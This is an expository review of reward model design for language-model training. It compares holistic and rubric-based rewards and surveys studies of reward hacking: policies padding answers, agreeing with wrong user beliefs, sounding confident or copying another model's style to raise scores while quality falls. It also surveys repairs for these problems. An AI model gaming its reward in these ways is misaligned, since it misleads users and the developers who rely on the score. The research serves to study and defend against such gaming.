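# Decomposed and holistic reward models: which is easier to audit and harder to exploit

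## Reward models and the two designs

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. AI developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models. The practice became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. People could pick the better of two answers even though nobody could write a formula for a helpful one. A reward model trained on many such choices can then score answers that no person has read.

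A holistic reward model gives an answer one overall score, while a decomposed reward model scores several attributes separately, such as correctness and clarity, and combines the scores by an explicit rule. Many recent decomposed models use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria often written for a single prompt. Each criterion is one checkable statement about the answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) present rubrics as "a scalable and transparent alternative to opaque reward modeling".

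### How training uses the score

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, because it assigns a probability to every answer it might give. In each round of training, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) simplifies the update to the product of the direction in parameter space that makes an answer more likely and a number for how good the answer was. The answer becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The update doesn't depend on the reasons for the score, so whatever raises the score becomes more common, whether or not the developers intended it.

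Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to apply a reward model, and it doesn't change the policy's parameters. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Researchers often use it because the amount of selection is easy to quantify. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly, from about 6 for 1,000 answers to about 10 for 60,000.

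Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does change the parameters. It takes small steps: once an answer's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction the reward favours, that answer stops contributing to the update. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward to expect, and the update depends on how far the actual reward departs from the prediction. In RLHF, developers also subtract a KL penalty, so that the policy maximizes

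$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty holds the policy near the kind of answer it gave at the start, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. How far it may safely move depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the divergence that grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data.

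Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. The policy gives several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses groups of eight and writes the comparison as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the group's mean reward, G is the number of answers, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The resulting advantage, A_i, applies to every token (word or word fragment) of answer i. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage in the group is zero.

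Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the spread, the absolute size of the rewards hardly matters. If every gap in a group shrank to a tenth of its size, the advantages would stay almost the same. Small differences between answers, including those caused by the judge's mistakes, can therefore affect training as much as large ones.

### Proxy reward, gold score and reward hacking

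Training optimizes a proxy reward, which stands in for what people want because nobody can compute that directly. To tell whether a policy has really improved, researchers need a better measure of quality that they keep out of training. They call its output the gold score.

Human judgment would be the natural gold score, but it is expensive to collect in bulk. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a cheap substitute that most later work has copied in some form. They replaced the human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and track the gold score at every step. However, this gold score shows only how far the proxy has departed from the larger model,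 and people might disagree with both.

Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward while true quality falls. Typically, the proxy reward and the gold score both rise at first, then the gold score peaks and declines while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may earn just as high a proxy reward on new prompts, because it has learned to raise that reward rather than true quality.

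Researchers draw the boundary in different places. For Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, what matters is whether hacking is possible. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J is the average reward a policy earns. Their example is a household robot whose reward is a sum over the rooms it cleans. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy, and loses to it in truth. The test is severe. If policies may act at random, every pair of reward functions fails it unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them is constant.

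*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by outcome, counting a policy only when its true reward has dropped below that of the policy it started from. This excludes a policy whose true reward rose and then lost half of that gain, which is reward hacking in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense is more useful for comparing reward models because it includes losses as soon as true reward starts to fall.

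*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the divergence between the two measures to compression. Human aims have many dimensions, but the reward compresses them into one, so very different answers can get the same score, and optimization drifts toward whichever is easiest to produce. This explanation also applies to decomposed reward models, which keep the dimensions separate for longer but still combine them into a single number.

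### From one learned score to a weighted list

The standard holistic design is the Bradley–Terry reward model, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen answer y_c to the rejected answer y_r:

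$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

which is small when the model gives the preferred answer a clearly higher score. Only differences count, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing and the scale has no natural zero. In most implementations the reward model is a language model with one small extra layer, which turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. The annotators' reasons never enter the data. If they preferred an answer because it was correct, or because it was long, the record looks the same.

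Instead of training a reward model, a developer can also prompt an existing language model to act as judge, for instance by asking it to rate an answer from 1 to 10. The lower price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and one AI judgment less than a cent. If the judge receives only general instructions, its rating is as holistic as a Bradley–Terry score.

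A holistic judge may also receive a rubric. It reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional" beside the criteria, and returns one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues named this implicit aggregation. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), for example, one language model writes a rubric for every training question in advance, and a judge uses it to produce a single score. Anyone can read the criteria but not how the judge weighed them, which is why *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models, describes the method as a black box.

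Separate scores appear once the reward model learns attributes one by one. Annotators or a judge rate each answer on K attributes, and the model learns to predict the list of ratings by regression. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| R(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \big\|^2$$

where R(x, y) is the list of K predicted scores and **r** the list of ratings. Good ratings of this kind are harder to gather than simple preferences, and the list is not yet a reward, because something still has to combine it.

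*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that uses a second network to combine its attribute scores. This network reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that sum to one, one for each score, as documented in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models. The weights change from prompt to prompt. The developers fit the second network to ordinary preference comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, so ArmoRM's weights are partly holistic even though its scores are decomposed.

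The fully decomposed design fixes the weights in writing. A judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the normalized weighted sum

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where k is the number of criteria, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues, who use rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones, with 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Take a rubric with one essential, one important and one optional criterion. An answer that meets the first and the last earns (1.0 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.65. The formula also works with graded scores in place of ones and zeros. With a single criterion, such as "the final answer matches the known solution", it becomes the pass-or-fail reward that developers use for mathematics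 and code.

In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) the judge returns a verdict of true or false on every criterion together with a one-sentence reason, and a formula turns the verdicts into the reward. That leaves a far longer paper trail than a single rating. The designs differ in how much of the judgment someone has written down:

| Design | Written criteria | Separate scores | Written weights |
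|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | No | No | No |
| Judge giving one rating | General instructions | No | No |
| Implicit aggregation | Yes | No | Labels that the judge interprets |
| ArmoRM | Names of attributes | Yes | No, a network computes them for each prompt |
| Weighted sum over a rubric | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The same choice in decision analysis

Decision analysis helps people choose when their aims conflict and the outcomes are uncertain. It took shape in the 1960s and 1970s and is based on utility theory, in particular a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, numbers can represent them, and the person acts as if maximizing the average of those numbers. It does not supply the numbers, so the analyst has to elicit them. When advising on the site of a new airport, for example,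 an analyst could ask officials to judge each site as a whole, or ask about cost, noise and travel time separately and add up the results. Judging whole sites leaves nothing out, but people do it inconsistently when the options differ in many ways at once, and they struggle to explain their verdicts afterwards. Separate judgments are easier to make and defend, but the analyst has to choose the list of factors, set their weights and show that adding them up is legitimate. The author of a rubric has to do the same. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* traces rubrics to educational assessment, where examiners make a similar distinction between holistic and analytic marking.

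### An example: ibuprofen and blood pressure

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. The sound answer is to check with a doctor or pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, make several common blood-pressure medicines less effective, and damage the kidneys when combined with some of them. A judge scores three answers from 0 to 10 on each of correctness, coverage and clarity, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

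| Answer | Correctness (0.5) | Coverage (0.3) | Clarity (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right but thin | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7.3 |
| B: right and full | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7.4 |
| C: wrong on the central point, exhaustive, clear | 4 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 |

Answer B's total, for instance, is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. Best-of-n with these three answers would return B. Under GRPO the mean is 7.23 and the standard deviation 0.17, so the advantages are about +0.4 for A, +1.0 for B and −1.4 for C. Training would make B more likely and C less likely, as it should.

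However, C trails the best answer by only 0.4 points even though it tells a patient that a risky combination is fine, because coverage and clarity supply 5 of its 7 points. If a lenient judge gave it one more point for correctness, C would score 7.5 and rank first. An annotator comparing whole answers might have rejected C immediately for being wrong, or might have been misled by its thoroughness, and a holistic score would not show which had happened.

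A reward model's auditability is how well a person can check which qualities earn reward, how much each one counts, and whether the individual scores are right. Its exploitability is how much reward a policy can gain without answering better.

A reward that is easy to audit can still be easy to exploit, although auditing can help. People can correct a reward they can read, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy scored on several attributes at once should find it harder to score well with a poor answer. But a policy could still gain from padding under the scoring in the table above, even though every step is open to inspection. If answer A added a page of loosely related warnings and the judge raised its coverage from 4 to 7, its total would go from 7.3 to 8.2, well ahead of B. Conversely, a Bradley–Terry model whose training data included many padded answers that lost their comparisons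 might resist the same trick, even though an auditor would see only a number.

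## How a single learned score is formed and exploited

A Bradley–Terry reward model gets its score from a scalar head, the small extra layer on top of the language model. The head computes a weighted sum of the network's internal activations at the end of the answer:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}(x,y)$$

Here **h** is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that encodes the prompt and the answer, and **w** is a list of learned weights. Training adjusts both the weights and the network that produces **h**. Each comparison pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, with a force proportional to

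$$1 - \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. The force is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the preferred answer leads by two points. A pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore changes it very little, even if the ranking rests on a shortcut such as the number of words.

A prompted judge needs no such training. Its standards come from its earlier training, which for most chatbots included human preferences of the same kind. Judges also have biases. GPT-4, for instance, tended to favour an answer because of its position when shown two side by side, so in *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had it rate each pair twice, once in each order.

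### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is one unit better and also one unit longer. A reward model could then score answers as

$$r = a \cdot \text{quality} + b \cdot \text{length}$$

The two answers' scores differ by a + b in every pair, so the loss depends only on that sum. A model that rewards only quality (a = 2, b = 0) fits the data as well as one that rewards only length (a = 0, b = 2), and more pairs of the same kind would not show which model is right. The two models give different scores only when an answer's quality and length don't match, as in a padded answer, and optimization tends to find such answers.

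Real data shows a less extreme form of the same problem. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of test pairs. Their ordinary reward model ranked 70.1% of all pairs correctly, but its accuracy was 86.8% when the better answer was longer and only 39.3% when it was shorter, which is worse than chance.

### The overoptimization curve

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the rise and fall of the gold score followed two simple formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

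$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how fast the gains erode. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, and the larger ones did better because their β was smaller. Reward models of all sizes were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy five times as large gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

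Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy reward X̂ were the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, then the expected gold score of an answer selected for a high proxy reward would be

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

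Noise of this kind shrinks every gain by a constant fraction but never reverses it. The measured gold score fell, so the errors must have been of another kind. Systematic errors, which consistently overrate or underrate a certain type of answer, would cause such a fall.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later researchers have found similar limits elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, and that correcting for length did not stop the decline. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the original design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach grew roughly in line with √(log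 M), which rises by only 40% over that five-hundredfold range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Either way, a developer can't expect more comparisons of the same sort to allow much more safe optimization.

### Shortcuts in recent reward models and judges

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The length test gave each school mathematics problem a concise correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A sound reward model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not it is padded. A model from 2023 did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse, sometimes ranking a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had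 curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Expressing doubt also lowers an answer's reward. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged.

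Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They kept only questions that the reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
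| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63% | 60% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief and sampled 128 free-form answers to each, 64 that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

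Other shortcuts would be hard to guess in advance. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate with how closely an answer's wording matches the typical style of a particular language model. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, so a policy could gain reward by adopting another model's phrasing.

Judges have similar weaknesses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority votes with the choices of four trained reward models and three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of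 cases. The judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the trained reward models were close to the human rate.

A strong preference for a feature isn't always a mistake. The models chose the answer with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly did too, and the trained reward models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than 50%. The models seem to have amplified a weak tendency in the training data, where annotators had preferred the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer contained it. Across all five features, stronger expression of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices on the rewritten pairs (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

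### Taking length out of the score

The simplest repair subtracts a penalty from the reward for each token. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GRPO, a small Llama policy and one of the Skywork reward models. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their starting levels. A likely reason is that hedges take up words, so a policy penalised for length drops them, and the reward model already favoured confident answers. The paper calls this bias substitution, because the repair moved the pressure from one shortcut to another.

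ODIN builds the correction into the reward model. Chen and colleagues attached two heads to the same network, one for quality (r^Q) and one for length (r^L), and trained their sum on ordinary comparisons. An extra loss term steers length into its own head:

$$\mathcal{L}^{L} = \big|\rho(r^{Q}, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r^{L}, \text{length})$$

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is smallest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates with it perfectly. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. After training, the developers discard the length head and use the quality score alone.

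ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell by less than one point (70.1% to 69.2%). In a small study, eight students preferred policies trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, at similar answer lengths. But on pairs where the shorter answer was better, accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance. Zhang and colleagues later ran PPO against ODIN on prompts unlike its training data, and the gold score fell. They concluded that removing length alone is not enough.

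A correction for length bias can also work on average but fail among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n sampling compares. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates the relationship between reward and length over a whole set of answers and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation dropped from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models ended up penalizing length, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

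### Teaching the model what matters

Another approach changes the training data so that quality is less correlated with the features that usually accompany it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, which first prompts a language model to identify the attributes that determine quality for a given question, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these attributes. Each rewrite and its original form a new training pair, labeled according to whether the rewrite was meant to be better or worse.

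Crome also trains on pairs of answers whose differences should not affect the score. To make these, it attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a "tie". For example, two answers about ibuprofen are equally useless for a question about income tax, however long or polished they are. This teaches the model to ignore surface features that nobody has listed. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better answer first, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4 points and accuracy on safety questions by up to 13.2 points. It also improved best-of-n selection. The final model returns one number, although its training depends on a list of attributes.

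Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, avoid the list. They reason that an answer which addresses its prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct what the prompt asked. They train a decoder to predict an internal representation of the prompt from the answer alone, using four differently written answers to each prompt so that quirks of style average out. The decoder's error, s, then enters the Bradley–Terry loss:

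$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

where c and r mark the chosen and the rejected answer and k sets the strength. The effect is to lower the reward of answers that drift from the prompt. With a model of 9 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Given an on-topic answer and a long, polite one that wandered, the ordinary model chose correctly half the time and the repaired one 64% of the time.

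The gain was smaller in best-of-8 selection, where the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48.3% to 49.9%. Accuracy on safety questions fell by 1.5 points, since a proper refusal can look like a failure to address the prompt. An answer that does address the prompt can also be incorrect.

Training on altered data and changing the model's representation have only partly reduced sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a network that separates causal from non-causal features. With a sycophantic prefix, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points, and this one lost much less. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added rewritten pairs with the biased answer marked as worse, disagreement with people over all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, confidence and answer position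 by removing directions from a reward model's internal activations. But they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble consists of several reward models, trained for example from different random starting points. Developers average their scores, or cautiously take the lowest one, so that a policy gains little from an error that only one member makes. If each of m models has an independent error with variance v and all of them share an error with variance s, the error of the average has variance

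$$s + \frac{v}{m}$$

Adding members to the ensemble reduces only the second term. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share a bias toward longer responses or ones that agree with the user, and averaging their scores doesn't remove it. This is consistent with the finding by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Chen and colleagues, that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training and scoring.

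### Checking that a repair worked

Most developers test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such a test cannot determine how the repair will affect a policy optimized against the model. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, repair and test set, but a different starting policy in each. Every possible measurement on the test set gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward. Yet after optimization, one policy simply improves, another improves but picks up a different bias, a third swaps one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse because the repair removed too much.

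The remedy is to optimize one policy against the original reward model and another against the repaired one, then compare the two policies on true quality and on the other suspect features, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published repairs surveyed came with this evidence. Twelve were shown to improve the policy, but without evidence on whether other biases had grown. Even the full test covers only the features someone thought to measure, so an auditor of a holistic reward model still needs a list of attributes to check.

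### What one score can represent

A holistic reward model has an advantage when the value of one quality depends on another, as with hedging. Fein and colleagues argue that a sound reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. A formula that adds separate points for correctness and hedging can't produce this ranking, because hedging would have to lose points when the answer is correct and earn points when it is wrong.

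A scalar head can represent the full order, because the activations it adds up may already encode combinations such as "confident and wrong". Training may not produce the right combinations, however, and in all five models a general bias toward confident answers hid them. After Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction, every model scored direct answers higher on questions whose answers it had ranked correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions it had got wrong. A list of attributes could include "confidence matches correctness", but only if the person writing it thought of that attribute.

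Annotators who choose between whole answers can also respond to tact, a good example or a well-placed warning, even if no one has named these qualities. The preference for another model's phrasing may arise in the same way. Holistic models also usually learn from far more data, and Zhang and colleagues report that these models often score answers more accurately as a result.

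## Choosing the attributes: omissions and double counting

A decomposed reward depends only on the attributes in its list. If the list omits a quality, training does not reward the policy for preserving it. If the same quality appears twice under different names, it counts twice. Decision analysts have studied both mistakes for decades, and much of what they found applies to rubrics.

### How decision analysts build the list

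Analysts usually start with a value tree, also called an objectives hierarchy, which divides a general aim into more specific ones. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, use the example of buying a flat in London. Costs and benefits form the first level, and the benefits divide into space, character and closeness to work. Analysts score only the attributes at the bottom of the tree.

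An analyst can build the tree top-down, by asking what each general aim consists of, or bottom-up, by asking which differences between the available flats matter. Morton and Fasolo suspect that working top-down produces general criteria that are hard to apply to particular options, while working bottom-up produces specific criteria that are of little use for the next decision.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the usual requirements for the list of attributes in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard text. The list should cover everything important without redundant attributes, which lead to double counting. People must be able to measure or judge each attribute in practice. The list should also be as short as possible, and people should be able to judge its parts separately.

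These requirements conflict. A complete list tends to be long. Some important attributes are also hard to measure, so analysts often use a proxy instead. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes an experiment on pollution control in which people gave too much weight to emission levels compared with the illness that emissions cause. A rubric author makes a similar substitution by replacing "the answer is safe" with "the answer tells the user to see a doctor".

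People are also bad at completing the list from memory. Morton and Fasolo cite experiments in which participants named only about half of the objectives they later recognized as relevant when they saw them listed. Many analysts therefore show their clients a generic checklist.

### What optimization does to an omitted attribute

An incomplete list of attributes is a limited problem for someone buying a flat, because the flats already exist and the buyer will probably notice that the top-ranked one is beside a motorway. But a policy in training produces new answers in response to the reward, so it can find ones that do well on the listed attributes and badly on everything else.

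In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this must happen. They describe a state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that a person values. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower limit b_i. An optimizer then maximizes a proxy that rises with J of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

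Their first theorem is that if the process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit. If one were still above it, the optimizer could reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed one. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, since the lower limits might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is one, which is that for every value of u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Every incomplete proxy then eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided that the lower limit of some omitted attribute is low enough. Without the condition, this is not guaranteed. Roughly, the condition means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. It typically holds when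 each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more of the others.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100 because users have limited attention. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which gives a utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

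| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises to its maximum and then falls below its starting level, while the proxy rises throughout. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the site ended up worse off than at the start no matter which two attributes the proxy included.

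The authors explain the turning point by an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the example, the sensitivity to attribute i is 1/(2s_i). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and only 0.07 for diversity, so rewarding revenue is sensible. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1. After that, increasing an omitted attribute is worth more than increasing a listed one, so a list that was useful early in training can become harmful later.

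One remedy is therefore to keep revising the proxy so that it contains the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the revisions, utility then keeps rising as long as the sensitivities differ. Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. The KL penalty in RLHF does this loosely by keeping the policy near its original answers, but it restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

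The theorems don't predict how much a language model would lose. The qualities of an answer don't always compete, since a policy that learns to reason better might give answers that are both more correct and clearer. Training also stops long before the proxy reaches its maximum, and once an answer meets every criterion in a rubric, sacrificing other qualities doesn't raise its score. But the argument also applies to a Bradley–Terry model that has learned to ignore some quality, and that omission is harder to find than one in a written list.

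### Rubrics that mostly reward additions

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the effect of omissions in actual training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, each with its own rubric. To limit the effect of mistakes in applying the criteria, they used a strong judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on about 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

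The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, without a rubric.

| Dimension | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

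The same judges made both comparisons, so a difference in judge capability can't explain the reversal. The judges may also be biased when they work without a rubric, but the most familiar bias, toward long and thorough answers, would have helped the trained policy.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what the rubrics contained. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the total weight. Absence-based criteria, which forbid something or require the judge to check independently that the answer's claims are true, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

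The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer about ibuprofen should contain, but not all the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. It also appears in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians rather than generated automatically. There, presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence-based ones 22.5%.

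A policy trained on such rubrics can raise its score by adding material. If it makes ten relevant claims instead of five, it will probably meet more criteria, and if two of the ten are false, it may lose no points for them. The trained policy's answers did become much longer, with more factual claims and more incorrect ones. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also tended to be longer and make more claims, but meeting absence-based criteria was not associated with either.

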